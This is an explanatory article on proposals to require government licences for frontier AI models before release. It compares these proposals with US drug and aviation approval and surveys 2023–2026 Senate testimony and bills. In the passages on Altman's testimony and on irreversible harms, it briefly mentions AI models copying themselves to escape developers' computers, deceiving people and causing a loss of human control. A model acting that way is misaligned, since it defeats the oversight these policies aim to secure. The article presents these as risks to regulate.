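# Licensing frontier AI: proposals that make developers prove safety before release

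## Licences, approval and the burden of proof

Frontier AI licensing would require companies to get a government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. American senators, AI executives and researchers proposed it in 2023. In its strong form, a developer cannot release a model until it has shown that the model is safe, so incomplete evidence holds up the release instead of leaving the public to bear the risk. Supporters compare this to the way governments approve medicines and aircraft. Opponents expect it to slow useful technology, protect the companies already ahead and give officials a power they may misuse. The United States has no such law. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order rules out any interpretation that would authorise mandatory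 licensing.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that such models are costly to develop, can be used for harmful as well as useful ends, and pose some risks to society as a whole. Developers make a model by training it, a long computation that uses vast amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. By 2024, training the most capable models cost more than a hundred million dollars, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating frontier AI based on aircraft certification.

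Once training ends, a company can use the model internally, on its own code or research. It may later release the model publicly, either through its own servers, where it can still cut off access, or by publishing the parameters, which is irreversible. A model can be stolen or do damage before public release, so it matters which of these steps needs a licence. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator authorise the training of any model whose training computation would exceed a large threshold. During training, the regulator would specify requirements and the developer would plan a test for each. The developer could deploy the model only after it had passed.

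### Five tools that people confuse

People often use "licensing" loosely to mean any government check on AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools. The debate over requiring proof of safety before release needs similar distinctions.

Disclosure rules require developers to hand over or publish information. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain large models to report test results to the government, but a bad result did not by itself stop a release.

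Registration requires developers to tell a regulator about a model or company, but gives the regulator no power to refuse it. It lets officials know who is building what and whom to ask when something goes wrong.

A licence permits an activity that would be illegal without it. It can attach to a company, as a bar's licence does, or to a single product. Some licences are close to formalities, granted to any applicant who pays the fee and meets the published criteria. Even so, a licensing system takes more to set up than a register. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, says licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for evaluation before release, which would take months if not years to set up.

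Approval regulation is the more demanding kind of licensing. In Carpenter and Ezell's definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may proceed. It differs from mandatory testing with disclosure because the regulator can refuse permission, and from an ordinary barrier to entry because the firm must run tests. The earlier *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004) draws the distinction by the regulator's discretion. A firm that has paid its fee and completed its forms is usually entitled to enter a market, but under approval regulation it must persuade an official who is free to refuse.

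The tests and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A firm that cannot sell its product without approval has a strong reason to test in the way the regulator prefers, and for longer than it would have chosen, since the regulator will probably want more evidence than the firm does. Most of the cost therefore comes from the experiments rather than the official decision. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that let this approval system work for medicines.

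Liability requires no permission before release, but a court can make a firm pay for harm afterwards. It is sometimes offered as the alternative to approval, though a country can have both. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine, a musician, had lost her forearm after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had approved the drug and its label, but a jury found the warning inadequate and awarded $7.4 million in damages. The US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the FDA's approvals were not a complete defence.

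### Burden, standard and default

A law that requires developers to prove a model is safe has to settle the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the default separately. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The default is what happens when nobody has shown anything or the regulator has not answered. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant goes free by default.

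The effect of shifting the burden of proof depends heavily on the standard of proof. Suppose the best estimate from tests on a new model is a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe. If the regulator can block a release only by showing that the model is more likely than not unsafe, the developer can release it. If the developer must instead show that the chance is below 1 per cent, it can't. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the developer would still bear the burden, but the rule would allow almost every release that the first rule would. If a proposal shifts the burden to developers without setting a standard, readers can't tell much about which models it would allow.

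A law can put the whole burden of proof on the developer and still allow the product's release if no official objects by a certain date. The choice of default matters most when the regulator is slow, short of staff or undecided, as a new agency facing a new technology would be much of the time.

So there are five questions to put to any scheme:

1. What triggers it: training, internal use, release, or some measure of size or capability?
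2. Who must show what?
3. To what standard?
4. Who decides?
5. What happens if nothing is shown, or if the regulator is silent?

### American drug law as a worked example

Most proposals for AI approval borrow from medicines, and American drug law has answered these questions in three different ways. Until 1938 a firm could sell a new drug without any safety test, because the act of 1906 banned little beyond adulterated drugs and false labels. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, and dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA could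 seize the stock only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied an alcoholic solution, and the product contained no alcohol.

The deaths hastened the U.S. Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A second disaster, in which the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, led to the Drug Amendments of 1962. The table compares the three laws on the five questions.

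| | 1906 act | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sale of an adulterated or falsely labelled drug | Sale of any new drug across state lines | Sale of any new drug across state lines |
| Who must show what | The government, that the firm broke the law | The firm, that the drug is safe for its labelled use | The firm, that the drug is safe and that it works |
| Standard | Ordinary proof in court | Adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods | The same for safety; "substantial evidence" for effectiveness |
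| Who decides | A court | The FDA, with appeal to a court | The FDA, with appeal to a court |
| Silence | The drug stays on sale | The drug may go on sale after 60 days | The drug stays off the market |

The 1962 amendments ended the rule that let a firm start selling a new drug if the government did not act in time. Under the 1938 act, an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government wrote to the applicant to postpone the date, which it could do until the 180th day at most. To keep the drug off the market, the government had to give notice, offer a hearing and issue an order of refusal before that date. The 1962 amendments required it to approve the application or offer a hearing within 180 days, or a longer period agreed with the applicant, and contained no clause approving the application if it missed the deadline. Accounts of this history often describe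 the change as an extension of the time to object from 60 days to 180, as *Certified Safe* does, but the government could already take 180 days under the 1938 act.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, described the old default in recollections published by the FDA. Approval was automatic after 60 days if the reviewers had no objection or simply forgot to respond. Someone reminded them on the fifty-ninth day to make sure they had sent a letter if they had a concern, but she understood that an application had once slipped through. Her supervisors gave her thalidomide in September 1960, a month after she joined, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She and two colleagues found the application deficient and told the manufacturer, Merrell, that it was incomplete. Each such letter could restart the 60 days, and the FDA historian John Swann told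 WTOP that this happened several times (*She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*, 2024). The delay lasted until news of the birth defects arrived from Germany in November 1961.

Authorities disagree about whether Merrell had to prove that thalidomide was safe or Kelsey had to prove that it was dangerous. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court stated that before 1962 the FDA had to prove harm to keep a drug off the market, and that Congress then shifted the burden to the manufacturer. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* also says that Kelsey needed proof of danger. The FDA's history dates the manufacturer's duty to prove safety to 1938. The 1938 act supports the FDA's account, because it allowed the government to refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or if it had "insufficient information" to decide. Kelsey's conduct also fits that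 account. She had no evidence about birth defects when she held the drug back, and she recalled that the objections rested largely on the absence of evidence that it was safe.

The Court's version is partly right about the default. From 1938 onwards the firm had to supply the evidence, but to block a drug the government still had to act in time and give reasons it could defend at a hearing. If the regulator did nothing, the drug could be sold. The main change in 1962 was that inaction no longer let a drug onto the market.

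The burden of proof also changed once a drug's application had taken effect. Under the 1938 act, the government could then suspend the application on safety grounds only if new experience or new tests showed the drug to be unsafe. Doubts that would have justified refusal within the 60-day review period were no longer enough. The 1962 amendments narrowed that gap by letting the government withdraw approval if the drug was "not shown to be safe" when new evidence was considered together with the old. If a drug posed an imminent hazard, the head of the department could suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

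The 1962 standard required firms to show a drug's effectiveness with "substantial evidence", which meant adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug would have its claimed effect. Firms had to run proper trials, but they did not have to remove all doubt.

When the default is no release, slow reviews can harm people who need the product, as a case about generic drugs illustrates. A 1984 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on applications for generics. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit found that the agency was breaking this deadline. By the FDA's own figures, it had taken 262 days on average, and some pending applications would take between 389 and 669 days. The court still refused to order faster decisions, because moving one company up the queue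 would only push the others back. Barr's drugs stayed off the market while the agency was breaking the law, and the judges observed that this might hurt poorer patients, who most needed cheaper medicines. Under the 1938 rule, drugs the FDA had not reviewed by the deadline would have gone on sale.

American drug law sets different defaults for trials and sales. A firm that wants to start human trials files a separate application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trials may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. That rule was still in the Code in January 2025. The firm cannot sell the drug, however, until the FDA approves it. The difference makes some sense, since a trial exposes fewer people and produces the evidence the FDA needs to decide on approval.

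Thalidomide also showed the danger of regulating only the sale of a drug. Merrell never won permission to market it in the United States, but the company had given it to many more physicians than the thirty or forty investigators it named to the FDA, and some were told they need not keep careful records. *Certified Safe* puts the number of abnormal births in the United States at 17. The 1962 amendments therefore let the regulator demand animal tests before human ones, and proper records of who was receiving the drug. An AI licence that applied only to public release would leave a similar gap, because it would not cover internal use. Drafters of any AI licence would also have to decide, separately for training, internal use and release, whether a developer may proceed if the regulator does not respond.

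## What was proposed in 2023, and what became of it

People who called for AI licences in 2023 rarely said what should happen if the regulator did not respond. Several also did not say how safe a model would have to be. Some wanted developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. Others would have given a licence to any company that ran the right safety programmes, which is a much weaker requirement.

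In April 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, made an early call for a licensing regime before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. He said the government should be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. He also wanted it to demand guarantees of security before deployment, but did not say what would count as a guarantee.

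### Sam Altman's agency

The idea reached a wider public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The official record of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if the choice were theirs. Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke a licence. He then proposed safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape from the developer's computers. Finally, he proposed independent audits by experts who could say whether the model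 met the safety thresholds.

Those three rules together amount to approval regulation, because a model that failed the tests could not go on the market. Altman's other statements were softer. In his opening remarks, he said the government "might consider" licensing and testing. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. Only licensing would let a regulator refuse a release, and Altman left the choice between the two to Congress.

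Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest rule would be to require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, though the amount would have to change as training methods became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as being able to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. That would be more accurate, but a developer often can't know what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, so a capability threshold works better for a licence to release than for a licence to train. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what models could do at the time.

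The standard was the weakest part of the proposal. Kennedy asked in a written follow-up for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before deployment. Altman (2023) replied in *Questions for the Record*, dated 22 June. He described how OpenAI made its own decisions, but listed no test that every model must pass. A safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater or newer capabilities than earlier ones. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point that it believed to be safe enough.

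Altman had also told the hearing that OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 after training it, partly to decide what the standards would be. A company that sets its own standards after training the model has not met the kind of burden of proof that a drug manufacturer must. An agency could fix this by setting the tests in advance, but Altman's written answers gave it little to start from. He wrote that licence holders "could be required" to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards, though a developer can do both and still have an unsafe model.

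*Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI the week of the hearing, argued that Altman and others who thought like him had not explained how licensing would work. It quoted the legal scholar Margot Kaminski as "a little perplexed" by the proposal, and suggested waiting a year or two before passing a major bill.

Altman's proposed licence was also in tension with his account of how OpenAI makes models safer. In his written testimony, he argued that a developer cannot anticipate every use, abuse or failure before release, and that learning from real-world use is vital to building safer systems. OpenAI therefore released models gradually to larger groups and corrected them along the way. If he was right, some of the evidence for a model's safety does not exist until people use it. No developer could obtain a licence that demanded all the evidence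 beforehand, so the agency would have to accept less evidence or permit a limited release first.

OpenAI soon called for regulators to have stronger powers over more advanced systems. According to Pillsbury, a law firm that summarised the hearing and its aftermath, the company argued on 22 May for an international authority over AI above a high capability threshold, such as superintelligence. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment". The power to restrict deployment comes closer to a veto than anything in Altman's written answers to the senators.

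### Gary Marcus's safety case

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, sat beside Altman and asked for more than he did. The first rule Marcus proposed to Kennedy was a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. To get a licence, a company would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would also have to explain why the benefits outweighed the harms. Qualified outside scientists would then judge whether the company had done enough. Marcus also wanted a monitoring agency with authority to recall products already in use.

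This proposal puts the burden on the developer more plainly than Altman's does, because the company has to persuade the reviewers rather than leaving them to find a danger. It still gives the reviewers wide discretion over the standard. That is defensible for a new technology, since nobody in 2023 could have written a complete list of tests.

Marcus proposed basing review on the number of people a product would reach. "If you're going to introduce something to 100 million people", he told Kennedy, somebody should look at it first. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) compared the process to clinical trials. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. For large deployments, companies would have to submit a safety case, and examiners could ask for more data or safeguards. At the hearing, he suggested that a company might release a product to a million or 10 million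 people and find the problems before expanding to 100 million or a billion.

This partly resolves the tension in Altman's position, because a limited release can provide evidence for a wider one. American drug law similarly distinguishes between trials and sales.

However, the number of users is a poor guide to some dangers. A model that could help one person make a biological weapon is dangerous even with only a thousand users. A company that publishes a model's parameters also can't control how many people run it. Because Marcus aimed his review at deployment and wanted research to continue, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without making a safety case.

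Marcus's own example shows how hard it could be for a developer to prove safety. He said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave language models access to the internet and to source code. People outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company released plugins for ChatGPT. Marcus wanted an agency that could ask for reassurance about cybersecurity before a release. A safety case for the plugins would have had to cover what people outside the company were likely to build next.

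In the same written answers, Marcus also used "licensing" in a different sense. He recommended that the government require AI systems to be licensed and watermarked so that courts could trace liability for harm. Such a licence would identify whom to sue, and a regulator could issue it without judging whether the system was safe.

### Who objected

Senator Lindsey Graham pressed the witnesses with a comparison to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He proposed an agency that could issue and revoke AI licences, and Altman and Marcus agreed.

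When asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate AI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, answered, "I don't think so." IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for uses that pose the greatest risks to people. A company that used AI for those high-risk purposes would assess its impact, test it for bias and attest that it had done so, but would not need permission to build the underlying model.

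IBM's opposition had limits. When Graham asked whether the tools should need a licence, Montgomery said "some of them, potentially, yes". Later Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency, and she replied, "Oh, absolutely." In its summary, Pillsbury wrote that "the witnesses" proposed that an agency license programs as safe before deployment, but only two of them did. Montgomery conceded parts of the proposal under questioning.

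Google also preferred existing regulators. In comments to the US Commerce Department in June 2023, it supported a central body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that would advise the agencies already overseeing each sector, rather than a "Department of AI". So the large companies did not all support licensing, although the hearing left many people with the impression that they did.

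The two senators who led the subcommittee also had doubts, though four months later they proposed a licensing agency together. Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, though he did not want to rule out lawsuits. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation.

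### Microsoft's licences

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023). As Fortune (2023) reported, the company thought existing law could handle most applications of AI, but not powerful general-purpose models. It wanted a new agency to license those models, and licences to be required for the data centres that train and run them.

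Large data centres are attractive to license because they are much easier to find than a file of model parameters and must be running before anyone can train a frontier model in them. But a customer can train a dangerous model in a secure, well-run data centre, so licensing the data centre can't replace assessing the model.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described how a model licence would work in remarks reported in GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*. Before deployment, the developer would inform the agency of its testing, and the model would have to meet requirements for safety protocols. Informing the agency is only disclosure, but the requirements would make the scheme approval regulation if the agency could refuse a model that didn't meet them. Smith compared the licence to others that people need in life, which suggests that he meant the agency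 to have that power. He left the agency to define which models would need a licence.

### Development licences and deployment licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, was the most careful of that year's proposals. The 24 researchers who wrote it came from universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they noted that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. They gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards.

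The group wanted experts from many organisations to develop safety standards, and wanted developers to register and report so that regulators could see what they were building. To make companies comply, it considered two main kinds of government power. The government could let developers go ahead and have a supervisory authority identify and punish breaches of the standards, or it could require them to get a licence beforehand for "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI.

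With a deployment licence, the regulator can look at test results because the model is finished, but the decision comes too late to prevent theft or internal misuse. A development licence could prevent both, but the regulator would have to decide before there was a model to test, based on the developer's security, its plans and its forecast of what the model might do. That evidence would be weaker, and demanding proof of safety at that stage could block almost all development. Still, the researchers' reasons for regulating, particularly hidden capabilities and rapid spread, point towards some control over development.

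Anderljung and colleagues also proposed an initial set of safety standards. Developers should assess a model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, and let outside experts scrutinise it. The results should then determine whether and how to deploy it, with options ranging from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release. Unlike a rule that only requires testing, these standards would restrict or prevent release if the results were bad enough. The researchers did not say how much risk would be too much.

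Their definition of a frontier model also shifted part of the burden of proof to developers, because it covered models that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone had shown that they did. The group thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify, and suggested starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation. They acknowledged that the definition was not yet precise enough for a law.

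### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 7 September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released a Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Licensing is the first of five parts in the text published by Blumenthal's office. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models with high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

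To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit licence applicants, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. A separate part of the framework would let people sue AI companies for harm. The conflict-of-interest rules and the right to sue addressed the objections Hawley had raised in May.

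The senators' framework requires developers to prove that they have good procedures, but not that their models are safe. Suppose a company tests its new model thoroughly and finds that it gives useful help to people making biological weapons. Under the framework's wording, the company would still qualify for a licence because it has maintained its testing programme. The oversight body might argue that releasing the model was poor risk management, but the senators gave it no standard it could use to win that argument.

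Procedures are still useful, because a company that has to test is more likely to find a danger, and would be in a difficult position in a lawsuit if it found one and released the model anyway. The framework is best understood as a licence to operate, backed by liability. Supporters and opponents who took it for an FDA for AI attributed to it a power that it did not contain.

Some supporters wanted to add the power to refuse a license, or something close to it. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, urged Congress to write the framework into law. It proposed that the licensing body examine how well the technical safeguards worked, how the developer protected the model from theft, and what the model could do in areas such as writing malware, designing biological weapons and deceiving people. The group also wanted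 a fast track for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk. These assessments would give a regulator evidence for refusing a license, though Congress would still have to say when it could refuse.

CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, made the related point that before the government can license AI developers properly, it has to define safety and the harms it wants them to prevent. Microsoft's Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step". In Microsoft's longer response, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, he hoped the senators would give more attention to AI's opportunities as well as its risks.

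The table puts the five questions from the previous section to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | What the developer must show | Standard | Who decides | If the regulator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Developing or releasing a model above a capability threshold | That the model passes set safety tests, with independent audits | Left to the agency and outside experts | A new agency | Not stated |
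| Marcus | Release to a very large number of people | A safety case, and benefits that outweigh the harms | The reviewers' judgment | An agency like the FDA, with outside experts | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Deploying a powerful model; running the data centres behind it | Its testing, and that it meets safety requirements | Left to the agency | A new agency | Not stated in Smith's remarks |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Deploying, and perhaps developing, a model that could be dangerous | A risk assessment that outside experts have scrutinised | Standards that experts would develop | A licensing body, or an authority that punishes breaches | Depends on the design chosen |
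| Blumenthal and Hawley | Developing a model like GPT-4, or one with high-risk uses | That it maintains four safety programmes | None for the model itself | An independent oversight body | Not stated |

Marcus's proposal shifted far more of the burden of proof to developers than Blumenthal and Hawley's did, with Altman's in between. Suppose tests showed a 40 per cent chance that a model was unsafe. Marcus's reviewers could refuse it without having to prove anything. Altman's agency could refuse it if it had failed one of the set tests. Under the senators' framework, the developer would keep its licence as long as its programmes met the requirements.

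The empty last column is a more serious omission than it looks, because a law can require an application and still treat the regulator's silence as permission, as the American drug act of 1938 did. An AI bill based on any of these proposals could have made companies wait for a licence or let them proceed if the regulator did not respond.

### Licensing in Congress after 2023

CSET noted press reports that the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would become the basis of a bill, but a year later it was still an outline. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed it as proposed but not enacted in a copy of the text collected in September 2024.

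In April 2024 four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, sent Senate colleagues a framework that would let a regulator refuse to license a frontier model. It covered only extreme risks from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A developer would notify the government before training a frontier model, but would need a licence before deploying one. The regulator would evaluate whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats, and could decide how widely the developer might share it. It might allow open release of a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

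That design resolves more of the five questions than the 2023 proposals do. The narrow list of threats gives the regulator something definite to assess, and the graded licence gives it options between full release and none. The word "sufficient" still leaves the standard of proof undefined. Like the earlier framework, the design was a set of principles, not a bill.

In the same month, the Center for AI Policy published a model law for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency for frontier AI and required permits for the systems of greatest concern. The model law is one of the stronger proposals because the agency could have stopped a release by withholding a permit.

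The politics had shifted by 2025. Altman returned to the Senate that May and called requiring government approval of models before release "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal followed their 2023 proposal with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained on more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over information that could include a model's code, training data and parameters. Any company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

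The bill would ban a developer from releasing a model it refused to hand over for testing. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the results were alarming, so this is mandatory testing with a strong penalty rather than licensing. It carries over the main weakness of the senators' 2023 framework. The bill could still lead to stronger regulation, because the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within about a year, drawing on the test results. Congress would then have to decide whether such results should ever be enough to stop a release. Congress has not enacted the bill, the model law or either of the senators' frameworks.

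## The case for making developers prove safety first

Congress has passed none of these proposals, but some of the scientists who built the field still want the strong version. On 6 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, said on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI companies should have to satisfy a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. He told the host, Nayeema Raza, that a drug company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell a medicine, and that the work this takes costs roughly a billion dollars. He thought AI should face at least that requirement. His remarks appear in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

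Hinton did not want AI development to stop. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview, he had just attended a closed briefing for US senators, and the comparison with drugs was the idea from it that persuaded him. He also guessed that the world had a year or two before things became much worse. If he is right, an agency that takes years to set up would come too late, which favours starting with a small, simple regime.

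The idea of FDA-style approval for AI is at least nine years old, though Shibu (2026) presented it as new in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. *Certified Safe* cites a 2017 law article called "An FDA for Algorithms" and a 2019 Wired piece that called for FDA-style trials of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the Wired piece's three authors.

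Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, two months after Altman. Bengio asked for licences that would require developers to evaluate and reduce potential harms, admit independent auditors and accept restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. Russell wanted the government to order recalls of systems that broke basic rules, such as a rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons. He would not excuse developers who said current models made such rules too hard to meet. In his view, a company that can't make its model comply has a reason to keep it off the market, and the public has no duty to accept it in the meantime.

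In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, he modelled it on FINRA, which polices Wall Street brokers, and AI companies would fund it. In 2023 Google had wanted to leave this work to existing regulators.

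### Other dangerous industries already work this way

Supporters' simplest argument is for consistency. Governments don't let a company sell a heart valve or fly passengers in a new airliner on its own assurance that the product is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, compared medical devices with foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. It concluded that foundation models may pose risks similar to or greater than those of devices in the FDA's highest risk category. If so, the difference in treatment needs a better justification than that foundation models are software.

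The precedents also suggest why a veto matters more than advice. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traces the FDA's "big stick" to its control over market entry.

Aviation appears to have the best record. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that American commercial aviation had seen two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure makes certification look more effective than it was. It leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified. Boeing had persuaded the agency to waive one of its requirements and had hidden what it knew about unsafe systems. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, though that was a failure of air traffic management more than of aircraft design. Flying is still remarkably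 safe, but that is due to pilot training, traffic control and decades of crash investigation as well as certification.

Not all dangerous industries need government approval for new products. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if it doesn't. Road crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year, yet hardly anyone proposes that regulators approve each new model before it goes on sale. The precedents show that a country can run an approval system for complicated products without destroying the industry. To show that AI should be regulated like airliners rather than cars, supporters also need an argument about the kind of harm it might do.

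### Some harms nobody can undo

Inspectors could not retrieve every copy of a model once thousands of people had downloaded its parameters. By contrast, a car manufacturer can repair faulty brakes in cars already on the road, and in 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the 234 gallons that remained of the poisonous elixir. Even if a company could switch its model off, a disease that someone had designed with the model's help would keep spreading.

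In the journal *Science* in 2024, Bengio and other leading researchers described risks that included "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems." Lawsuits and recalls would be useless after such an event and of little use after a lesser catastrophe. The US Department of Transportation values a life at more than $13 million when it weighs safety rules, so a pandemic that killed a million people would do over $13 trillion in harm. No AI developer could pay that, and a company that can't pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it.

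A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken approval. If a regulator refuses a model in March and better tests show in June that it is safe, the regulator can approve it then. The formal version of this argument, which rests on the unequal harms of the two errors, needs more care than supporters usually give it, because delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a useful technology.

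The argument from irreversibility is good, but many licensing proposals cover more than it justifies. A biased hiring tool does damage, but a court can order the company to fix it and compensate the applicants. Irreversibility supports a licence aimed at a few extreme dangers, like the one Romney and three other senators outlined in 2024, much better than it supports a licence for every high-risk use of AI. It is also a stronger argument against publishing a model's parameters than against offering the same model from servers the company can turn off.

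### Those who create a risk should justify it

Patients who take a new drug accept some risk in the hope of a benefit, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic that an AI model made possible would not have agreed to any risk, and many of them might never have used the model. *Certified Safe* treats this as a market failure because the risks fall on very large populations while developers and their customers collect most of the rewards. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore release too early.

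Competition gives developers more reason to rush safety testing. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI pressed its safety team to hurry through its tests of a model to meet a launch date. Even if the staff were sincere about safety, they worked for a company that stood to lose customers by waiting.

The argument is moral as well as economic. Someone who wants to expose other people to a danger owes them a justification, and a lack of proof that it will hurt them is not enough. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Supporters of licensing argue that a company whose chief executive signed that statement cannot reasonably ask the public to prove the danger. Huxiu (虎嗅网) similarly complains that developers now act as both athlete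 and referee.

The argument that a few firms are gambling with everyone else's lives is weaker the more widely AI's benefits are shared. It is too simple as it stands, because more than a billion people use AI, many of them for free, and some of those who bear the risk also get medical advice or tutoring from it. Still, people can benefit from a product without having agreed to every risk its maker takes, and those who benefit most from faster releases are not a random sample of those who would suffer from a disaster.

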